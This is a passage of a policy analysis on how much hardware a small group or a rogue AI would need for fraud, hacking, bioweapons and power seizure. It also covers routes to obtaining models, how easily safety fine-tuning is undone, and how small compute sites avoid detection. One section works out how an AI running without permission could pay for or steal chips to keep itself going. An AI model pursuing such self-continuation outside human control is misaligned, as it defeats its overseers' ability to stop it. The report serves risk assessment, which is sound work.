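| 100 | gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 5 | 6.5 kW | $15,000 |
| 100 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 72 | 94 kW | $210,000 |
| 10,000 | gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 500 | 650 kW | $1.5 million |
| 10,000 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 7,100 | 9 MW | $21 million |
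| 10,000 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | 174 | 330 kW | $510,000 |

The rents assume $4 per chip per hour, the median price for an H100 on 25 November in Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026). Newer chips usually cost more. The power figures allow 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 or H200, as in an eight-chip server. They allow 1.9 kilowatts for each GB300, twice what the benchmark measured, because the benchmark left out processors and networking. A single agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro needs eight H200s only for their memory, and the same server could run about eleven such agents.

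The last two rows differ by a factor of 40 in the number of chips needed to run the same model. Part of the difference comes from the newer chip and the fast links inside the rack, which let 72 chips share the model's experts, and part comes from tuning. NVIDIA's engineers supplied the software settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis wrote its own for the H200 and expects that better ones exist. A small group is more likely to have old chips and untuned software, so the H200 rows are probably closer to what it would get. But one GB300 rack could serve over 4,000 agents on about 135 kilowatts, slightly more power than the shipping container in the earlier table of sizes.

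Agents that must work quickly need many more chips. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Larger models also need more chips. Based on figures in SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on H100*, the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3 can serve only two or three users per chip at 50 tokens per second each, compared with 20 for gpt-oss, though M3 ran at 8 bits and gpt-oss at 4.

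Published speeds can't always go straight into the formula. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives 71,955 tokens per second per chip for long coding sessions, but most of those tokens are old text that the chip takes from its cache with very little computation. The rows for gpt-oss come from short exchanges with no cached text to reuse, so they are only a rough guide to long agent sessions.

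### Fraud and propaganda

It is hard to know in advance whether a disinformation campaign needs a thousand posts or a million, so Puri's study estimates the scale from past cases, with a range around each.

| Past case | What Puri simulated | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which lost over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
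| A network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
| DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images of real people | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | One spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens | 1 to 2 seconds |

To measure the computation, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100 and used Nvidia's profiling software to count the arithmetic operations and the data read from memory. Puri then ran a simulation that combined these measurements with random values from the ranges in the table, for language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate for each campaign was the range that contained 95 per cent of the results. Because a real campaign might also involve background research or long reasoning, Puri multiplied the upper end by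 ten. Ten V100s still provided more computation than the upper estimate for every campaign.

The token counts alone make this believable. The largest email campaign in the simulation takes 12.5 million tokens, and the largest Twitter campaign takes 10 million. A gaming PC writing 60 tokens per second would finish either in two to three days. With Puri's tenfold allowance, the emails would take 24 days, which is within the longest time allowed. The phone fraud depends on how fast each reply comes, and adding machines doesn't shorten a single reply much. But the PC needs only half a second to write 30 tokens, which leaves some time for the speech software.

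Puri concedes that it is still unproven whether models under 30 billion parameters would do the job well enough, but the paper cites some evidence that they could. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. In two others, people recognised fake faces and fake speech from small models about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The evidence on phishing emails is less direct. Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and Puri notes that several open models under 32 billion parameters have since ranked above it in a public vote on chatbots' answers. But the vote measures which answers people prefer, and these models may still be worse than Claude 3.5 at keeping up a false identity over ten emails.

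These crimes have always required things that are harder to get than computing power. Puri's email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls accounts inside the company, and the Brexit campaign needed 13,000 Twitter accounts. Fraudsters also need somewhere to receive the money and a way to move it before a bank notices. AI mainly replaces labour. If a person takes five minutes to write each email, the 10,000 emails in the Ubiquiti example take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A model on a PC is therefore most useful to a group that already has the accounts but lacks staff.

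Doubling the output also does not double the damage. The Brexit campaign was small, and Puri says it is thought to have influenced the outcome, although showing that tweets changed votes is much harder than counting them. Some threats do grow with computing power, and Puri gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples.

### Research-level hacking

Finding a new weakness in a cryptographic scheme is much harder than writing emails, and one recent example has a published cost. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model found a faster attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had missed the weakness in two years of review. For the smallest version of HAWK, the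 attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The discovery endangered no one, because larger versions remained impractical to attack and nobody was using HAWK yet.

Several copies of Mythos worked together on the problem. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it, which shows how extra copies can help with research as well as with volume. Their supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

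Those two numbers set a rough ceiling on the hardware:

chips ≤ cost ÷ (hours × rent per chip-hour)

If the whole $100,000 had gone on renting chips for 60 hours, it would have paid for 833 chips at $2 an hour each, 556 at $3, or 417 at the November median of $4. Running 556 to 833 chips would take about 0.7 to 1.1 megawatts, which is more than a container can supply but much less than the 10-megawatt site in the earlier table. This assumes that Anthropic charged at least as much as the chips cost and that the work was spread evenly over the 60 hours.

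The real number was probably much lower. Anthropic's prices also have to cover research, staff and profit, and the agents spent some of their time waiting for mathematical software, which mostly runs on ordinary processors. In a second project Anthropic describes, which took about a week and also cost roughly $100,000, Mythos wrote a billion tokens while improving the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* implies that each B200 produces about 180 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second. At that rate, nine or ten B200s could write a billion tokens in a week, whereas $100,000 would have rented 200 to 300 chips for the week at $2 to $3 an hour each.

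If the HAWK project also took a billion tokens, writing them in 60 hours would need about 26 B200s. Renting those would cost around $4,000 at SemiAnalysis' retail price of $2.60 an hour, and perhaps twice that in today's market. This assumes that Mythos needs about as much computation per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. The agents' texts were probably also longer than the benchmark's, and longer texts slow the chips down. A fair guess is a few dozen to a few hundred chips. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many for three days if it had a model this good.

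Having such a model is the harder condition. Anthropic notes that within one year, language models went from being unable to attack the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A warehouse full of chips running the earlier models would probably have found nothing. Checking the results also takes skilled people. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a computer could run it from start to finish. An attack is also easier to check for a criminal who can try it on a real target.

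The best recent evidence about open-weight models in this area comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British and American government institutes tested the model in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. One test was a long simulated attack on a company's network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, which the institutes had considered the best open-weight model for such work a month earlier, averaged step 11. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks.

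The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and first gave it access to the network. Such an attack needs only modest hardware. GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight professional graphics cards, and a group could use a single agent to attack one network at a time. Many small firms and local offices have weak defences, so a model doesn't need to match the best closed ones to do damage. Against a bank with a full-time security team, the abilities Kimi K3 lacks would matter more than the number of copies running.

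### Biological weapons

Chips are the smallest obstacle to making a biological weapon. Answering one person's questions, even for a year, takes one H100 for a model like gpt-oss-120b or one server for the largest open-weight models. The main disagreement is over how much the answers would help.

The case for worry rests mainly on tests of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave untrained people access to language models for computer-based biology tasks and found that they did substantially better. Its introduction cites an earlier test in which the leading reasoning model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical laboratory problems, even in the experts' own specialities. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes furthest, arguing that existing models can already guide a motivated user to develop a biological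 weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the need for years of training used to limit who could attempt this, and that leading models now offer parts of an expert's judgement cheaply and on demand.

A November 2026 trial that included an open-weight model points the other way. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but it also says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the trial is weak grounds for reassurance. The trial also does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

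None of this evidence comes from laboratory work. Reflection's trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would have worked. Puri similarly points out that even if a model could produce the molecular structure of a virus, the user would still need a laboratory to make the virus. A group that can afford a gaming PC may well have no suitable laboratory, no supplier willing to sell to it and nobody with manual skill and years of practice. The virologists' test is worrying because troubleshooting is one of the things that practice teaches, so models may be reducing one of these obstacles while leaving the others in place.

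Specialised biology models, which work with genetic sequences or protein structures rather than ordinary text, are another possible source of help. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that they still do poorly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. A small group couldn't fix that by buying more chips to run them.

A large advantage in computing may not help defenders much. As Puri points out, they might have to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population, which takes factories and clinics no matter how quickly an AI system designs the vaccine.

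### An AI system that supports itself

An AI system running without permission would have to find its own hardware and keep it. If it rented chips, it would have to earn the rent. At $4 per chip-hour, one copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro running alone on eight H200s would need about $23,000 a month. Eleven copies sharing that server would need about $2,100 each, and copies sharing a full GB300 rack would need about $50 each. A copy of gpt-oss-120b sharing one H100 with 19 others would need about $150.

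A competent software agent could plausibly earn $150 a month, and perhaps $2,100. A system that can keep paid work could therefore afford the chips, but it would also need bank accounts, customers and a rental company that doesn't ask who is paying. People could help with all of these, whether or not they knew they were dealing with an AI. Losing its rental account could shut down every copy on the server at once, so the system would need savings and a second host before it was at all secure.

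Stealing computing power avoids the rent but makes large models hard to run. At 4 bits per weight, plus the scaling factors stored with the weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 900 GB, so it would have to be split across at least 29 gaming PCs with 32 GB graphics cards. If each PC handled some of the layers and passed its result to the next over the internet in 20 milliseconds, every token would take more than half a second. A task of 100,000 tokens would take 16 hours, and it would stall whenever an owner switched off a PC. Running many tasks at once would make better use of the machines, but each task would still be just as slow.

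A small model presents fewer problems because it fits on one computer. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode, in which malicious software used a small language model on the victim's own machine instead of contacting a server. In a test, it completed one limited task with a good deal of help from its developer. Clark adds that most computers have neither a language model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one, and that AI malware that spread by itself would have to take computing power from other people's machines.

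That leaves a trade-off between a model's ability and the number of computers that can run it. Models small enough for millions of home computers are the least able to keep themselves running without human help, while the models that come closest to doing so need servers, which their owners monitor more carefully. The institutes' conclusion about Kimi K3 and weakly defended networks assumed that a person directed the model and that it already had access to the network. A system acting alone would have to direct itself and find its own way in. The trade-off will weaken as small models improve and more computers come with AI chips.

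### Seizing power

A hidden machine seems less suited to taking over a country than to any other harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It focuses on leaders of top AI companies, heads of state and military officials, who already control data centres, ministries or troops. It also assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, which it described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time.

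The number of copies matters more here than in the other cases. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. Using Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation, they calculate that if AI then matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each doing the work of a person. By the same arithmetic, a group with 100 H100s could run between one copy and 8,000. Eight thousand tireless experts would be a formidable organisation, but the company could run a million times as many copies.

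The argument also depends on exclusive access. In Davidson and colleagues' account, one way a few people could stage a coup is by having abilities that nobody else can match, so one remedy they propose is to share advanced systems among several independent parties. A group running an open-weight model has no such advantage, because its opponents can download the same file and run it on more machines. A group that secretly discovered a far more efficient method would be an exception, as in Byrnes's scenario of a small team in a basement.

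Even where surveillance or propaganda could help someone take power, computing is seldom the scarce resource. Suppose a regime wanted a model to process 10,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 10 million people. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for gpt-oss-120b on a workload that is mostly processing input, that would take about 130 H100s. A small group could just about rent them, for some $380,000 a month, but it would lack the access to the messages that a government with control over the phone networks would have.

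A small group's lack of physical force also limits the harm it could do. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, and they worry that future armies of robots might obey one person or be hacked. If armies come to depend on such robots, a small group with a very good hacking model could become more dangerous, because it could take control of them without having to persuade soldiers. Until then, the most worrying small group is one inside an AI company or a government, using hardware already known to exist.

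## Where a small group would get the model

The hardware estimates so far assume that the group already has a model. It could train one from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or use stolen weights. It could also pay a company for access to a model, but then the company could see what the group was doing and cut it off.

### Training from scratch

As noted earlier, training a language model takes roughly this much computation:

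training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Running the model on a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

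A smaller run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a model with 90 billion parameters and 1.85 trillion tokens of text. The time it takes depends on the chips:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Chips in large training runs often average 30 to 40 per cent of their peak speed. At 30 per cent, the run would take 926,000 chip-hours on H100s. A thousand H100s would finish in 39 days, and the hundred that fit in a shipping container would need just over a year. At $4 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $3.7 million. The chips would use about 1.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling, which is roughly what 110 American households use in a year. The same method gives 3.1 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the roughly 2.8 million DeepSeek reported on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

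Newer chips do the work faster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on 51,000 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack would do about 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so a single rack could handle the smaller run in that time, using about 173,000 chip-hours. The rack would cost around $3 million to buy and draw about 200 kilowatts, using roughly half a gigawatt-hour over the run.

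The best-known models took far more. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama come from their developers, and the others are Epoch AI estimates. The last two columns use the same assumptions as the example.

| Model | Training FLOP | H100-hours | Rent at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10^24 | 0.9 million | $3.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 million | $12 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 million | $78 million |
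| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35 million | $140 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 61 million | $240 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 460 million | $1.9 billion |

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run when Epoch AI listed it in 2026. The leading companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so any number for the newest models is a guess. Epoch found that training computation for leading models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run by the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be too high, since GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used much less computation.

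Companies that own their chips pay less than these rents because they spread the purchase over several years of use. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Unless someone discovers the much cheaper kind of training that Byrnes expects, a criminal syndicate with $1 million could not pay for even the example run, and it would also need skilled engineers, a good collection of text and money for failed attempts.

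### Training across several sites

Developers can split one training run across several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. The sites then average their calculated changes and apply the result to every copy. They normally do this after each batch of text, sometimes every few seconds, so large companies connect their sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

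An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for training a large model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such a connection would take 5,000 years. Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting each site make many updates before the copies merge, and by compressing the data that the sites exchange. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis all use them openly. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

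The largest such run with a published result is probably Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026. Its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as the example run. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives a figure of more than 70, probably because people could join and leave during the run. According to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, each participant's chips cost about $50 an hour. If Clark's 160 chips averaged 40 per cent of peak speed, the run took a little over five weeks and cost roughly $900,000.

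TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the record to a different model with 100 billion parameters. But Macrocosmos trained it on only 48 A100s, which at half their peak speed would take about two years to match the computation used to train Covenant. The network behind Covenant planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026, so a larger model may exist.

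Covenant's test results suggest that it is hard to train a good model cheaply. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and BlockEden.xyz compares that score with the one for Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Meta used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant needed a little over half as much computation for a similar model. If training had become three times as efficient each year, as some estimates suggest, Covenant should have needed only about a twentieth of Meta's computation. Training over the internet accounts for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the leading companies' data and methods, which volunteers don't have.

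Some experts doubt that spreading a frontier training run across several sites would keep it secret. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power, and that cloud companies know who is renting large amounts of it. The article adds that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining, which could make future runs easier to divide. Rahman's (2026) modelling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that developers could spread large runs over sites below proposed registration limits, at costs from millions to billions of dollars. Dividing a run makes each site smaller but doesn't reduce the total bill, so it is more useful to a rich organisation than to a small group.

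### Adapting an open-weight model

The computation for fine-tuning follows the same formula, but with far fewer tokens. Suppose a company wants a 32-billion-parameter model to answer customers in its own style and has 10 million tokens of examples. Training on them takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 can do in under two hours for about $7. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take a million times as much computation.

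Fine-tuning needs so little text because the model already has most of the knowledge and skill it needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Fine-tuning mainly changes which abilities a model uses and how it uses them. It can improve a model's performance noticeably, but it won't give a weak model the expertise of a virologist.

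The largest models are harder to adapt because the machines need enough memory to hold the whole model and some extra data for training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, which releases such models and has an interest in that conclusion. They also acknowledge the main weakness in their argument, which is that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A group may therefore not have to do any fine-tuning itself.

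### How durable the safeguards are

Companies that run their own models can add filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, usually from training the model to refuse certain requests.

Casper and colleagues found that attackers have consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers test these methods, the best withstand only several hundred. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo it. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken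 its safeguards by accident.

Researchers now study the gap between claims about tamper resistance and the results of outside tests. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests, describes a crisis in making evaluations reproducible and realistic, as each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defences and finds that they erode as training continues. It argues that surviving a short test means little because the attacker decides how long to train, and in most realistic situations someone who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

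Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered text resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had patched after training, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computation for training the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

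Filtering training data works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when developers remove a whole field of science, as in tests on biological risks, but OpenAI's gpt-oss gained little from the filtering its developers tried. Removing hacking skills without harming defensive security work is an unsolved problem because the two overlap so much. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document.

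A newer paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), questions even the good results. It points out that two models can contain the same information but respond very differently to further training because their weights are arranged differently. It reproduced the apparent resistance of a filtered model in an unfiltered one just by changing this arrangement, and concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. A filtered model still starts without the dangerous knowledge, but its general scientific knowledge may let it learn the rest quickly. Relying on filtering alone would be unwise until other teams have tested this.

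Developers can't improve the safeguards in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Removing safeguards also matters more as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and a copy without them grows with the model's size.

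### Stealing unreleased weights

A small group could get a model better than any it can download only by stealing one. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND devised the five-level scale usually used to rate how well a company protects its model weights. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against states.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that RAND had assessed both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security as at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own risk report from August, Anthropic says that neither its security nor any other leading developer's is good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also says its current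 safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws.

Better protection would slow the companies' own work. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who says it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are recruiting former intelligence staff.

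Recent break-ins show that small teams can get surprisingly far. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Claude. The attack was friendly, part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor (attacksurfaceai, *Closing the AI Security Gap*). Neither case shows that an outsider could copy a model's weights. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, because the company can end the access once it notices.

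Level 3 security is meant to keep out attackers such as a syndicate with ten people and $1 million. The companies may not fully meet that level, and AI is making skilled hacking cheaper, so their security has little margin against such a group. A group with someone inside the company has a better chance. A state is more likely to steal the weights, and a small group might then get them through a leak or a sale. The group would still need servers that can hold the model, and possibly software that only the original developer has.

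### Paying for access

Renting access to a model from its provider requires no hardware and gives the group a better model than it could download. It is also the easiest route for others to monitor, because the provider can check who its customers are and look for signs of misuse. The provider can also change the safeguards and close accounts. These controls sometimes fail, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards through some companies' fine-tuning services. But the provider can fix a weakness for every user at once, and a group loses access to the model when its account is closed.

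Some companies have used paid access to copy models indirectly. US security agencies say six Chinese AI firms used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A small group couldn't easily do this at the same scale, but it would benefit if one of those firms later released its model's weights.

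| Route | Cost of getting the model | Hardware to get it | What the group would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at 10^24 FLOP | About $4 million, plus staff | 1,000 H100s for 39 days | A model probably years out of date |
| Downloading open weights | Nothing | None | A model several months behind the best |
| Fine-tuning open weights | From a few dollars | One chip for a small model, servers for the largest | The same model with different behaviour |
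| Stealing weights | Unknown | None, but servers to run it | Possibly a model better than any on sale |
| Paying a provider | A fee for each use | None | One of the best public models, under supervision |

Downloading an open-weight model, with or without fine-tuning it, is the only unmonitored route that an ordinary small group can clearly afford. A model that the group trained itself for $4 million would be worse than one it could download for free.

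### If developers stopped releasing strong weights

If new releases stopped, all the existing copies would stay in circulation. A small group would still have models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and people could keep fine-tuning them and distilling them into smaller ones.

If open models stopped improving, they would fall further behind the best closed models. According to Mozilla's figures, closed models can now handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If closed models kept improving at their current rate, that ratio would be about eight after a year. The wider gap would help defenders who had access to closed models, and it would put research-level hacking further out of a small group's reach. It would do less to prevent harms for which current open models are already good enough, such as fraud.

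A small group could not soon train a model like Grok 4 itself. By spending $1 million on H100s at $4 an hour each, it could do about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/1,850 of what Grok 4's training took. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run with that much compute could match Grok 4 in about 2032. Cheaper chips would make this possible sooner, but Covenant's results suggest that a small group would miss much of the gain in efficiency.

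All the main developers would have to stop publishing weights, since a single strong release is enough to supply everyone. They work in China, France and the United States, under different laws and with different commercial reasons to publish. Staged release is a less drastic option. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai let selected security partners test the model first, then opened paid access, and published the weights last. That gave defenders some time to prepare, but once the weights were public, a small group could get them as easily as those of any other open model.

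## How small a computing site can be and still be found

A group that has downloaded a model still needs somewhere to run it. Most of the systems described so far would fit in one room and draw less than 100 kilowatts. The chance that somebody notices depends on what signs the room gives off and how many ordinary buildings give off the same ones.

### The signs a site gives off

Computers that work around the clock use almost as much power at night as during the day. Most commercial buildings use far less at night, so constant high use is unusual in an electricity company's records. Much of the computers' cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use.

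The building is less distinctive. Even a 10-megawatt site can be smaller than a typical warehouse, which Pilz and Heim put at 2,500 square metres in *Compute at Scale*. Internet traffic doesn't help much in finding a site either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the heavy traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the building. A gaming PC writing 60 tokens per second produces only a few hundred bytes of text per second, which is less data than a phone call.

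Other signs come from paperwork and from the people who sell the chips, wire the room, repair the machines and pay the bills. Large sites need building permits, and Epoch AI often gets a data centre's precise address from such documents when published satellite images don't show where it is.

As a computing site gets smaller, its power use and heat fall in proportion to its computing capacity, but the purchases and people it needs fall more slowly. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 1/500 of the power of a 10-megawatt site, but they still cost more than $500,000 new, and at least one person has to know how to run them.

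### From 10 megawatts down to a container

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a site would look like from above at three sizes. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, it must shed about 10 megawatts of heat. Operators remove it with large water-cooled plant or with rows of cooling towers, which evaporate water and make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers next to it is unusual enough to attract attention.

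A 1-megawatt site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, with two to six cooling units inside and ordinary condensers outside. Air conditioning of this general kind serves 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

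Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and capture a building from the side. But like satellites, they can photograph only the outside, and they need access to the airspace.

The smallest size on Koopmanschap and Barten's scale is a container. The last two rows of the table add two smaller sizes, the 16-chip limit in the strictest proposed agreement and a single PC.

| Size | Power | Cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
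|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Commercial air conditioning | Millions of medium-sized businesses |
| 16 H100s | 20 kW, or 25 to 30 with cooling | Small commercial air conditioning | A restaurant kitchen, or about 16 American homes |
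| Gaming PC | Under 1 kW | None beyond its own fans | A fan heater on a low setting |

Sixteen H100s give off as much heat as ten household fan heaters running day and night, so the room would be uncomfortable without air conditioning. From outside, the building would look like any other with an air conditioner. The PC would only warm a bedroom.

These limits depend on power use, so more computing will fit below them as chips become more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving at its current rate, the container will hold about 1,000 H100-equivalents in five years without looking any different.

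The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Investigators could miss a larger site if its operators hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with such hiding, nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that this range is very uncertain.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten's limit for satellites is based largely on one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centres or something else. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university's computing cluster.

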